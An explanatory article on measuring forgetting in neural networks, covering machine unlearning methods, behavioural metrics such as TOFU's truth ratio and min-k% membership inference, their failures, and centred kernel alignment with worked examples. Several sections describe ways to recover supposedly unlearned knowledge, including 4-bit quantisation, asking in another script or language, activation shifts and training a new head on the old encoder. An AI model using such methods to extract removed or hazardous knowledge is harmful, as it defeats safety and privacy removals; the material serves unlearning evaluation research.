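# Measuring what a neural network has forgotten: representation-level measures and behavioural metrics

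## What forgetting means in a neural network

Forgetting, in machine learning, is the loss of something that a neural network learned earlier. It can be a fault, as when a network that has just learned a second task does worse at the first, or deliberate, as when a person asks a company to remove their data from a trained model. Researchers usually measure both kinds with behavioural metrics, which they compute only from a model's outputs. Common ones are accuracy, perplexity and membership inference. But a network can stop giving an answer while it still holds the information behind it. To find what remains, researchers can use representation-level measures, which they compute from a model's activations, weights or gradients.

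### Encoder and head

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes its output in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, usually applies a simple rule such as setting negative results to zero, and passes the new list on. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given input. Training changes the weights a little at a time to lower the loss, a number that grows with the network's errors. The gradient of the loss is the direction of weight change that would raise the loss fastest, so ordinary training steps the opposite way. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations still vary with the input.

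A neural network can be divided into an encoder, the layers that turn an input into a list of features, and a head, the last layer or layers that turn those features into an answer. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) write an image classifier as f(x) = g(h(x)), where x is the input, h is the encoder and g is the head. In a language model, the head turns features into a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Where to divide the network is partly a matter of convention. Yong and colleagues divide it just before the prediction head, but any layer would work.

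A network's activations depend on its input, so comparing two networks, or one network at two different times, requires running the same inputs through both. These inputs are called the probe set. For n inputs and d features, each network produces a table with n rows and d columns, and many representation-level measures start from a pair of these tables. A probe set that contains none of the forgotten material can miss a change that affects only that material.

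Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, describe the knowledge in language models as spread over many weights and entangled with other knowledge, so a change aimed at one fact can disturb related ones. This makes it hard to remove a fact cleanly. It also means that nobody can confirm the removal by checking whether a single entry has been deleted.

### Forgetting as an accident and as an aim

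In continual learning a network learns tasks one after another, often with little or no access to the earlier data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, credit McCloskey and Cohen with the first formal account of what happens next, "catastrophic forgetting": training on the new task ruins performance on the old one. For a sequence of T tasks the survey defines the amount of forgetting as

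F = 1/(T − 1) · Σₜ [L(θ_T, Xₜ) − L(θₜ, Xₜ)],

where Xₜ is the test set of task t, θₜ the weights just after the network learned that task, and θ_T the weights at the very end. If L is the loss, F is the average rise in loss on the earlier tasks; if L is accuracy, forgetting shows up as a negative number. The formula is entirely behavioural. Nothing in it depends on where in the network the loss of performance arose.

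Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the place. They split CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, into two tasks of five classes each, and trained networks with a shared body and a separate head for each task. Training on the second task lowered accuracy on the first. They then put the highest layers of the body back to the weights they had had before the second task, left the lower layers as they were, and saw a large part of the old accuracy come back. The lower layers had evidently gone on producing features that the old upper layers could use. (The reset also puts old weights back into the network, so it locates the loss better than it proves that the network still held everything.)

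Machine unlearning is deliberate forgetting. The motives include privacy law, above all the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's data protection regulation, as well as copyright disputes and the wish to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Knowledge that remains hidden in the network is useful in continual learning, because the old skill may be easy to recover, but in unlearning it means the procedure has failed.

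### The forget set and the three models

Unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence is to be removed, and a retain set, which is the rest. The original model is trained on both sets. The unlearned model is the original model after a procedure meant to remove the forget set's influence. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

In machine unlearning, the usual standard is a model retrained without the deleted data. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, call a removal procedure exact if, for every input, the resulting model's output has the same probability distribution as the retrained model's. The definition compares distributions because each training run produces a slightly different network, owing to random starting weights and a random order of examples. Retraining satisfies the definition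 trivially, but for a modern network it can take weeks and cost millions of dollars, so most practical methods only approximate it. Continual learning has no customary standard of this kind. The natural comparison there is with the same network before it learned the new task, and the old task's data serves as the forget set.

Researchers disagree about whether retraining should define forgetting. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) argue that the right definition depends on the use. For privacy, the error on the forget set should be as high as a retrained model's and no higher, since an unusually high error can itself reveal that someone deleted the example. For removing a bias, they want the error as high as possible. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing a precisely specified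 forget set, judged against retraining, and to use other names for everything else. They point out that a request such as "forget how to make weapons" describes a policy about behaviour rather than a subset of the training data. The stricter usage is more useful for measuring what a network still holds, because a model retrained without the forget set shows what "nothing left" would look like.

Five methods come up again and again in the experiments:

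- Gradient ascent runs training backwards: it changes the weights so as to raise the loss on the forget set. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed it for language models as a plain reversal of sign in the training objective.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO), from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, lowers the probability p of each forget-set answer relative to the original model's probability p₀. It minimises the average of (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), with β a positive constant, so the push fades once p is small.
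- Random labelling gives the forget set wrong answers drawn at random and trains on those for a short while.
- SCRUB, the method of Kurmanji and colleagues, trains a copy of the original model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and to move away from them on the forget set.
- Representation misdirection (RMU), from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pushes the activations of one chosen layer towards a fixed random direction on forget-set text, and holds them near their old values on retain-set text.

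Only RMU has activations in its objective. The other four objectives depend only on the output. Their updates may also reach the encoder, but a change in the last layers that suppresses the answer lowers the loss just as well. But RMU pushes activations in a random direction, so they don't match those of a model that never saw the data.

### Suppression, erasure and damage

Suppose a language model has learned the biographies of two hundred invented authors. The set-up resembles *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an unlearning test that uses GPT-4-written biographies of fictitious people so that no other training data could contain the facts. One invented author, Teodora Vance, was born in Valparaíso, and the model correctly answers twenty differently worded questions about her birthplace. After someone applies an unlearning method, the model answers all twenty wrongly. Three different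 things could have happened.

One is suppression, in which the network still holds the information in recoverable form but no longer shows it in its output. For any question about Vance, the encoder still produces features that distinguish Valparaíso from other cities, but the head now gives Valparaíso a low score, and the model outputs "Lisbon".

After erasure, the features no longer indicate Valparaíso more strongly than a retrained model's would. The model has to guess, and it also answers "Lisbon".

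Damage is a general loss of ability that also lowers the score on the forget set. The model produces broken text about Vance, and about nearly everybody else. With made-up numbers, the four models look like this:

| Model | Birthplace questions right | Questions on other authors right | What the network holds about the birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 of 20 | 95% | All of it |
| After suppression | 0 of 20 | 95% | Most of it, unused |
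| After erasure | 0 of 20 | 95% | No more than a retrained model |
| After damage | 0 of 20 | 10% | Unclear |

All three altered models score zero on the forget set. Questions about other authors reveal the damage but don't distinguish suppression from erasure. Damage doesn't rule out suppression either, because a network whose outputs are badly degraded may still have most of its features intact.

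Real outputs are ambiguous in the same way. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) prints several unlearned models' answers to one TOFU question about the professions of an invented author's parents. The original model's answer was an estate agent and a doctor. The answer was a string of stray symbols after a form of gradient ascent, a single wrong job after NPO, and a statement that the professions were not given after RMU. The symbols suggest damage, but the other two answers could come from either suppression or erasure, and the wording alone isn't enough to tell which.

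Image classifiers show the same pattern. Yong and colleagues removed one class from networks trained on CIFAR-10. A retrained model had 0.00% accuracy on that class and 98.74% on the retain set. SCRUB did about as well on both measures, with 0.00% and 98.98%. UNSIR, another unlearning method, also scored 0.00% on the removed class, but it clearly damaged the network, as accuracy on the retain set fell to 27.55%. SCRUB's features for the removed class resembled those of retrained models much less than retrained models' features resemble one another, so its 0.00% score is not evidence of erasure.

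Yong and colleagues also prove that an unlearned model can match a retrained one's outputs on every example in the data and still differ from it internally, so testing outputs on that data cannot rule out such a difference. For example, one could add a feature to a retrained model's encoder that is large for forget-set inputs and zero for all others, and give that feature zero weight in the head. The outputs would stay the same, but anyone who inspected the features could identify the forget set.

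On this account, erasure is judged relative to a model retrained without the forget set. If the retain set contains a brother of Vance's who grew up in Valparaíso, a retrained model may well guess her birthplace. An unlearned model that guesses it equally often has no residual information, meaning information about the forget set beyond what a retrained model holds. Yoon and colleagues likewise note that lower scores are not always better, because a retrained model can give partly correct answers. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an absolute standard, which counts a class as deleted only when no layer retains a distinct representation of it. Even a network retrained without the class failed this test, because it had started from a checkpoint that already contained general visual features. The absolute standard suits someone who wants a capability removed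 whatever its source, but it is too strict for the removal of particular data, because features learned from other data are not traces of the forget set.

### Four questions about what is left

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) use a small experiment to show how much networks that suppress the same output can differ internally. Their network compresses sixteen input features into four numbers and then reconstructs the features. They trained it to stop reporting one feature, B, in two ways: with the encoder frozen, so that only the later weights could change, and with the encoder free to change at the same rate as the other weights.

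Centred kernel alignment and measures of drift compare activations on the same inputs to assess how far they have moved. Fisher information adds a comparison of how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. With the encoder frozen, the activations had not moved at all. With the encoder free, the average length of the vector that carries B into the hidden layer shrank from 0.2000 to 0.0023. Activations can also move without losing information, as when every feature vector turns through the same angle.

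A linear probe tests whether information can be read from a network's activations. It is a simple classifier trained on the frozen activations, and is different from the probe set. Samanta and colleagues scored their probe by the probability that it ranks an input with B above one without B, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored 0.867 with the frozen encoder and 0.511 with the free one. More flexible classifiers could still detect some of B in the free encoder's activations, so the score of 0.511 does not show that B was gone.

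A probe is separate from the network, so the information it finds may have no path to the network's output. Researchers therefore also intervene on the network to test whether it can still use that information. Samanta and colleagues restored one parameter in the last layer, the bias for B, to its earlier value. Detection of B by the network's own output rose to 0.820 with the frozen encoder but stayed at 0.501 with the free one. For language models, *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) copies activations from the unlearned model into the original and checks whether the original can still produce the answer from them.

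Relearning tests whether forgotten information returns with a little training. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) briefly fine-tune the unlearned model on no more data than the forget set contained, and record how much of the lost performance comes back. They take the data from the forget set, the retain set or unrelated text. When the data comes from the forget set, some of the recovery is new learning, and a retrained model fine-tuned on the same data would improve as well. Only recovery beyond the retrained model's improvement counts towards residual information.

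## Behavioural metrics and how they mislead

Behavioural metrics take little compute, need no access to the weights, and allow comparisons between very different networks. But some of them can mislead even about networks' outputs, let alone what remains inside them.

### The common metrics

Forget accuracy is the share of forget-set examples that a model gets right, and retain accuracy is the same share for the retain set. Researchers usually add test accuracy, on examples from neither set. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) instead report "unlearning accuracy", the share of forget-set examples that the model gets wrong. A score of 100% is the right target only when the forget set is a whole class. If the forget set is a random sample of images, a model retrained without them still classifies most of them correctly, because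 it has learned the same classes from other images.

Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

exp(−(1/N) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Higher perplexity on the forget set counts as forgetting. For TOFU, Maini and colleagues use the reciprocal of the answer's perplexity, which is the length-adjusted probability of answer a to question q, P(a|q)^(1/|a|), where |a| is the number of tokens in the answer.

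ROUGE scores compare a model's output with a reference answer. ROUGE-L recall, the version used in TOFU, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the reference. If the reference is "Teodora Vance was born in Valparaíso", the output "Teodora Vance was born in Lisbon" shares five of the six words and scores 0.83, even though the birthplace, the only word that matters, is wrong, while the output "Valparaíso" reveals the birthplace but scores only 0.17.

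Maini and colleagues designed the truth ratio to catch a model that no longer writes the exact answer but still favours it over false ones:

R = [average of P(wrong answer | q)^(1/length)] / P(paraphrased correct answer | q)^(1/length).

GPT-4 wrote the paraphrase and five wrong answers on the same template. The formula uses a paraphrase because training on one exact wording inflates the probability of that wording. If the paraphrase gets a probability of 0.6 and the wrong answers average 0.06, the ratio is 0.1. A model with no information about the author should give a ratio nearer 1. For a whole forget set, the benchmark compares the unlearned model's ratios with a retrained model's using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution. The "forget quality" is the base-10 logarithm of the test's p-value. Zero is the best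 value, and a pass mark of p = 0.1 corresponds to −1.

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found that forget quality depends heavily on the choice of reference answer. They applied gradient ascent to a Llama model with 1% of TOFU as the forget set, and forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03. Yet the model still reproduced forget-set answers word for word, including one that described an invented author's father as a florist and mother as a game developer. When they used the original answers as references instead of paraphrases, the score dropped to −31.05. A score of −5.03 is still a clear fail and would not justify certifying the model, but the improvement could be misread as partial forgetting.

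Membership inference tries to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data. For image classifiers, researchers usually train a second classifier to make that call. For language models, *Gap-K%* (2026) describes the usual procedure: compute a score for the text and predict "member" if it exceeds a threshold. This takes the model's token probabilities but not its weights or gradients. A popular score is min-k%, from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023):

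min-k%(x) = (1/|I|) · Σ_{t ∈ I} log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where I holds the k% of positions in the text to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. The idea is that unfamiliar text tends to contain a few words that the model finds very unlikely, while text from the training data contains fewer. Take a ten-token text and k = 20. If the two least likely tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, the score is −3.91. If training on the text has raised them to 0.2 and 0.3, it is −1.41, which points towards membership.

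Researchers summarise such a score by its AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 50%. As with accuracy, the right target is a retrained model's AUC.

### From missing outputs to missing information

Suppose that an unlearned model does as well as a retrained one on all these metrics. To conclude that the network no longer holds the information, one needs three premises:

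1. A good score means that the outputs on the test inputs do not show the information.
2. If the information is absent from those outputs, it is also absent from the outputs for other wordings, in other languages and in other ordinary conditions of use.
3. If the network held the information, some input would make it appear in the output.

The forget-quality result is a reason to be cautious about trusting a score, but a better score could fix that problem. Wider testing could partly fix an unrepresentative test. But no amount of output testing can ensure that a network's outputs show everything it holds, because the encoder can compute a feature that the head ignores.

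It takes very little to make the head ignore one. Xu and colleagues use a first-order approximation to explain why. If the weights θ change by a small amount δ, then

log p(y|x; θ + δ) ≈ log p(y|x; θ) + ∇log p(y|x; θ) · δ.

A minor update to the last layers can make the second term large, and accuracy then drops sharply while the deeper features stay as they were. With made-up numbers, suppose a model gives "Valparaíso" a probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. Lowering that word's score in the last layer by 10 divides the odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and leaves a probability below 0.1%. Only one number has changed. (It would also spoil every other question with the same answer, so a real method has to be a little more selective.)

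### Retraining only the last layer

Jeon and colleagues built a counterexample of this kind with a real network. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and set out to make it forget one of the ten classes by a procedure they call head distillation. They copied the trained model and froze the copy's encoder, so that only the head, a single linear layer, could change. Next they set the original model's score for the forgotten class to minus infinity on the training images, which gives that class a probability of zero and keeps the other nine in their old proportions. They then trained the copy's head to match these probabilities, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

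Head distillation took 6.2 seconds in total. Jeon and colleagues compared it with five existing methods, including random labelling, gradient ascent and SALUN, which mainly changes the weights most relevant to the forget set. It was roughly 30 to 60 times faster than these. All six methods reduced forget accuracy to zero or nearly zero. Head distillation came closest to the retrained model on membership inference and second closest on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its output probabilities and the retrained model's. Its test accuracy was comparable to that of the other methods. But its encoder is identical to the original model's, so it retains every feature of the forgotten class.

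The same study gives another reason for caution about membership inference. The attack's success rate on the forget set was 10.64% for the retrained model but 0.0% after random labelling, so an unlearning method can lower the rate too far as well as not far enough. For another method, Bad-T, the rate averaged 68.17% over five runs with a standard deviation of 42.80 points, so a single run could have given almost any result.

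Head distillation is an artificial case, and methods that update the whole network might do better, so Jeon and colleagues tested the encoders of the other methods. They replaced each model's head with a randomly initialised one, froze the encoder, and trained the new head on a random 2% of the full training data. For CIFAR-10 that is about 1,000 images, roughly 100 of them from the forgotten class.

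With the retrained model's encoder, the new head classified at most 41% of the forgotten class's test images correctly. This is well above zero because features learned from nine classes help somewhat with a tenth, and the head had now seen examples of it. With the encoders from Bad-T, SALUN and random labelling, accuracy exceeded 82%. Every head learned from the same small set of new images, so the gap of more than 40 points must come from differences in how well the encoders separated the forgotten class from the rest. This is residual information in the sense used here.

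Some methods pass this test. A model treated with COLA, which Jeon and colleagues designed to remove information from the features themselves, recovered about as little as the retrained model did. Their information difference index summarises this kind of comparison across all layers in one number. The test works best when the network was meant to forget a whole class, because a class leaves a large trace that is easy to find. It would be much less sensitive to the removal of a few photographs, because the network still has to recognise their class.

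### A membership score that rises while accuracy stays at zero

In the head-distillation experiment, membership inference suggested more forgetting than had taken place. It can also mislead in the opposite direction. Xu and colleagues sent Yi-6B, a language model with about six billion weights, 100 removal requests in a row. They carried these out by gradient ascent at a high learning rate, and then briefly fine-tuned the model on all the removed data. The figures are percentages:

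| State of Yi-6B | Min-k% AUC | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.8 | 78.9 | 65.5 |
| After unlearning | 26.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After relearning | 74.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The model's accuracy never recovered, on the forget set or on anything else, although the AUC alone would suggest that it forgot the data and then relearned all of it and more. Xu and colleagues explain the rebound by what the AUC compares, which here is the scores of forget-set texts with those of retain-set texts. Fine-tuning on the forget set may raise the probabilities of those texts faster than those of other texts, and the resulting gap is enough for a high AUC, even though the model can be nearly useless on both sets.

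The low AUC after unlearning, 26.1%, is just as easy to misread. Guessing would give 50%, so 26.1% means that forget-set texts usually scored lower than the others, and reversing the rule would separate the two groups with an AUC of 73.9%. A low value also doesn't show whether the loss will last. Gradient ascent at a learning rate six times lower left a similar AUC of 23.2%, but in that case relearning brought forget accuracy back to 80.0%. After random labelling at the high learning rate, the AUC was 65.1%, close to the original, although accuracy had fallen to zero. The min-k% score is reasonable for a working language model, but its AUC is close to uninterpretable once unlearning has wrecked the model's probabilities in general.

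### Rounded weights

Before releasing a language model, developers often quantise it, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Simple N-bit quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1), where max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the group. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested how this affects unlearned models. Models unlearned with methods that also protect performance on the retain set kept on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation.

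In one experiment, the forget set was the text of the Harry Potter novels, and the metric was the ROUGE overlap, out of 100, between the model's continuation of a passage and the original text. The unlearning method combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the retain set.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
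| Unlearned | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

At full precision, the unlearned model appears successful because it reproduces slightly less of the text than the retrained model. At 4 bits, it reproduces nearly as much as the quantised original. Quantising the retrained model has almost no effect, so rounding alone does not produce the novels' text.

The proposed explanation is that unlearning hardly moves the weights, because its methods use very small learning rates to avoid damaging the model. These rates are typically 10⁻⁵ or less, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the ordinary training of a Llama model with eight billion weights. If the largest weight in a group is 200, 4-bit rounding uses steps of 25, so every weight from −12.5 up to 12.5 becomes zero, whether or not unlearning had shifted it slightly. The 8-bit step is about 1.6, which is small enough to preserve many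 of the shifts.

This result is stronger evidence of suppression than most recovery experiments provide. Simple rounding uses no data, so whatever returned must already have been in the unlearned model's weights. Two more complex quantisation methods, which use general text to adjust the rounding, gave similar results on a set of news articles. With plain gradient ascent, which does nothing to protect the retain set, the forget-set score stayed at zero after quantisation, but the retain-set score did too because the method had damaged the model.

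Zhang and colleagues also tried a remedy, a larger learning rate restricted to the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. In the Harry Potter experiment, it held the 4-bit overlap to 16.4, but it also lowered the quantised model's score on the retain set from 51.3 to 35.5.

### Other languages and other wordings

Forgetting may also depend on the language of the question. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught a Qwen model the biographies, made it unlearn some authors, and then asked about them, varying the language used at each step. Another model judged whether each answer agreed in meaning with the reference. After learning in Chinese, the model scored 82 out of 100 on Chinese questions about the forget set. Unlearning in Chinese cut that score by 77 points, but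 unlearning in English changed it by 0, give or take 7. Unlearning carried over better between some other pairs of languages. A model taught in Turkish scored 99 in Turkish, and unlearning in English lowered that by 55 points, while unlearning in Russian lowered it by 16.

Xiang and colleagues then found that unlearning had mostly changed the models' late layers and left the alignment between languages in the early and middle layers almost intact. They also had a copy of the model unlearn a different group of authors, measured the typical resulting shift in activations, and subtracted that shift from the activations of the unlearned model under test. This recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, another language model. They computed the shift without using facts from the forget set, but tuned its strength on forget-set questions, so these figures are upper estimates.

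Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, extended the comparison to 174 combinations of language and script. To compare the methods fairly, they stopped each one once it had closed at least 95% of the gap between the original and the retrained model in the language of unlearning. They then measured how much of the gap remained in the other languages. RMU closed at least 90% of the gap in only 18.0% of them, and in the worst language 75.4% of the gap remained. Gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set did best, reaching the 90% threshold in 71.1% of languages. But it closed 110.5% of the gap on average, which means that part of its success came from often pushing the correct answer below the retrained model's level.

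A model that seems to have forgotten an answer may still give it when the question is written in a different alphabet. Skow and colleagues ran unlearning on questions in Latin letters. For a Hindi question about which genre an invented author mainly writes in, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 in the usual Hindi script. Wording also matters, though less. After unlearning, the model gave the correct answer to an English question with probability 0.827 when the question began "Tell me" and 0.621 when it was reordered to begin "What is".

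Unlearning in one language may not carry over to another, and a low score in the second language may reflect wider damage to the model's knowledge. The benchmark study *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found that transfer can run mainly one way. With one method, the target knowledge had an accessibility score of 0.519 in English after unlearning in Bengali, but 0.009 in Bengali after unlearning in English. In a separate test, which aimed to remove facts in Arabic only, NPO left the score for knowledge that the model should have kept at 0.596 in Arabic but at an average of 0.030 in the other languages. A tester who looked only at the forget set in those languages would have mistaken this damage for forgetting.

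### When behaviour may be enough

Behaviour still matters. If a company offers a model only through an interface that returns text, a user who wants Vance's birthplace can only ask questions and read the answers. Features that no question can bring to the output are of no use to that user. Mercuri and colleagues also define exact unlearning in terms of behaviour, by comparing output distributions for every possible input. On this view, behavioural tests mislead because they are too narrow, and the remedy is to test more behaviour.

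Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, call each way of getting at a piece of information an "access path" and propose three levels of testing: the original benchmark questions, changes that preserve the meaning, such as paraphrases and translations, and deliberate attempts at recovery. Their experiments show why the second level is needed. Of the seven unlearning methods they compared, only one passed TOFU's statistical test in English. The Llama model unlearned with that method also passed in Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but failed in Hindi script.

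Lizzo and Heck also consider the objection that a fixed benchmark is good enough when wider testing costs too much. They answer that it supports a claim only about the benchmark. That seems right, and it applies to their own proposal too. They accept that no set of tests can certify deletion, since there is always another path to try.

Cho and colleagues broaden the test in another way, by dropping reference answers altogether. For a question c, their metric, FADE, draws 100 answers from the retrained model (r) and 100 from the unlearned model (u), and estimates

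E_{x∼r}[log p_r(x|c) / p_u(x|c)] + E_{x∼u}[log p_u(x|c) / p_r(x|c)].

The sum is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows when either model tends to write answers to which the other gives low probability. It penalises both a model that still produces the answer and one that writes gibberish. By this measure, many methods that improved scores on traditional metrics left the model further from the retrained model than it was before unlearning. FADE needs a retrained model, which is rarely available outside experiments, and the result depends on which questions the tester asks.

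FADE would remove much of the error caused by badly chosen reference answers, but it would not reliably expose a method like head distillation, which scored well because its output probabilities were close to a retrained model's. This limitation matters more when people can access the weights. For a closed model, broad behavioural testing is reasonable evidence of what users can extract. Once the weights are public, anyone can quantise the model or train a new head on the old encoder, so a low score on the released model's own outputs gives little assurance.

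## Centred kernel alignment: comparing two sets of activations

Comparing the activations of an original and an unlearned model feature by feature rarely works, because two networks can encode the same information in different features. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares the similarities between inputs in each network. The score is high if inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other. Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), and it soon became the most popular score of its kind.

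### From activations to a score

A tiny probe set is enough to show the steps. It has four questions about the birthplaces of invented authors. The authors in questions 1 and 3 come from Valparaíso and the other two from Lisbon. Questions 1 and 2 are in English, 3 and 4 in Spanish. One layer of the original model has three features, with these values:

| Question | Feature 1 (language) | Feature 2 (birthplace) | Feature 3 (unused) |
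|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −10 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −10 | −1 | 0 |

We can write X = [10a, b, 0], where a = (1, 1, −1, −1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1). The birthplace is easy to read from the second feature, which is positive for Valparaíso and negative for Lisbon, but its values are only a tenth as large in magnitude as those for the language.

The first step in computing CKA is to centre the activations by subtracting each feature's average over all inputs. In this example the averages are already zero. The next step is to compute the Gram matrix K = XXᵀ, which has one row and one column per input. Entry (i, j) is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j, found by multiplying them feature by feature and adding the results. For questions 1 and 2 that gives 10 · 10 + 1 · (−1) + 0 · 0 = 99. The first row is 101, 99, −99, −101, so the activations for question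 1 are similar to those for question 2 and nearly the opposite of those for questions 3 and 4. A second network with activations Y on the same questions has a Gram matrix L = YYᵀ of the same size, even if its layer has a different number of features.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) then measures how well the two tables agree:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².

Here n is the number of inputs, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ centres the activations if they are not already centred. For centred activations, HSIC is the sum of the products of matching entries in K and L, divided by (n − 1)². It also equals the sum of the squared covariances between each feature in X and each feature in Y. Statisticians first used HSIC to test whether two sets of variables are independent.

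HSIC grows when the activations grow, so the last step divides that out:

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and the second form assumes centred activations. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 when one Gram matrix is a multiple of the other.

The kernel is the function that scores how similar two inputs are. The linear kernel is the dot product of their activations. A common alternative, the RBF kernel, is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their activations and σ sets how quickly the score falls as d grows. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and later researchers have nearly always used the linear one.

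### Rotation, scaling and stretching

Some changes to the activations don't affect CKA. Rotating all the activation vectors together, reflecting them or reordering the features changes no dot product, so the Gram matrix stays the same. If every feature is multiplied by the same number, that factor cancels in the normalisation. Centring removes any vector added to every input's activations.

CKA's invariance to translation matters for the choice of probe set. Suppose an unlearning method added one fixed vector to the activations for all forget-set inputs and did nothing else. CKA between the original and unlearned models' activations would be exactly 1 on a probe set of only forget-set inputs, but lower on a mixed probe set, because the forget-set activations would have moved relative to the rest.

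Stretching some features more than others does change CKA, even when the network compensates. If X holds the activations and W the weights of a linear head, the head computes XW. If the encoder is changed to produce XA, for any invertible matrix A, and the head's weights are changed to A⁻¹W, the head computes XAA⁻¹W = XW, so the output is the same for every input. In the four-question example, if A multiplies the birthplace feature by 100, the activations become [10a, 100b, 0] and A⁻¹ divides the head's weight on that feature by 100. CKA between the old and new activations is then 0.02, even though the network's behaviour and the information in the activations are unchanged.

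Earlier researchers compared activations with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of features in the two networks that correlate most strongly, whatever the size of those sums. The resulting score ignores every invertible linear map of the features. Kornblith and colleagues give several reasons against using such a score, including a short theorem. Suppose that a layer has at least as many features as there are inputs, and that no input's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. Then some invertible linear map turns any such set of activations into any other, so a score that ignores all these maps must give every such network the same value. This can happen in practice, because some layers of image networks have more features than the training set has examples.

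Their other reasons concern scale. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the activations vary most, so stretching a layer's activations along some directions changes what the network learns next. The directions with the most variation also agree between networks trained from different random starting weights, which suggests that the amount of variation is meaningful.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" supports this with a test on ten image networks with the same architecture, trained from different starting weights. For each layer of one network, the test looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA picked the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression from one layer to the other and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the CCA-type scores. The gap was much smaller for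 Transformers, the type of network behind language models, where all the scores did reasonably well.

This is good evidence that CKA can match layers, but not that it can detect a forgotten fact. Layers differ in the directions along which their activations vary most, and CKA gives those directions more weight, which helps to tell layers apart. A single fact may lie in a direction with little variation, so CKA could miss its loss.

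Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the choice of score matters less than this suggests. A linear head can undo any invertible stretch, but the layers inside a network apply rules such as setting negative values to zero, which leave less freedom for such changes. They prove that if two networks' activations match up to a linear map (plus a constant) at two neighbouring layers, then each feature that the task uses in one network has a counterpart in the other that is identical except perhaps in scale. They conclude that loose and strict comparisons give much the same result for networks of minimal size on hard enough tasks. The theorem helps little here, though, because it counts a feature as used only if the next layer gives it some weight, and a suppressed fact may sit in the very features that later layers ignore. It also still allows a single feature to be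 rescaled, as in the example, when the layer sets negative values to zero.

### Deleting a fact and adding a distraction

Suppose that unlearning really does delete the birthplace, so that the activations become Y = [10a, 0, 0]. Questions 1 and 2 now have identical activations, and so do 3 and 4. No classifier of any kind could recover the birthplaces from this layer. The calculation goes as follows:

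- ‖YᵀX‖² = 400² = 160,000, because only the language feature appears in both.
- ‖XᵀX‖ = √(400² + 4²) = 400.02, and ‖YᵀY‖ = 400.
- CKA = 160,000 / (400.02 · 400) = 0.99995.

The Gram matrices show why. The first row of the old one is 101, 99, −99, −101, and the first row of the new one is 100, 100, −100, −100.

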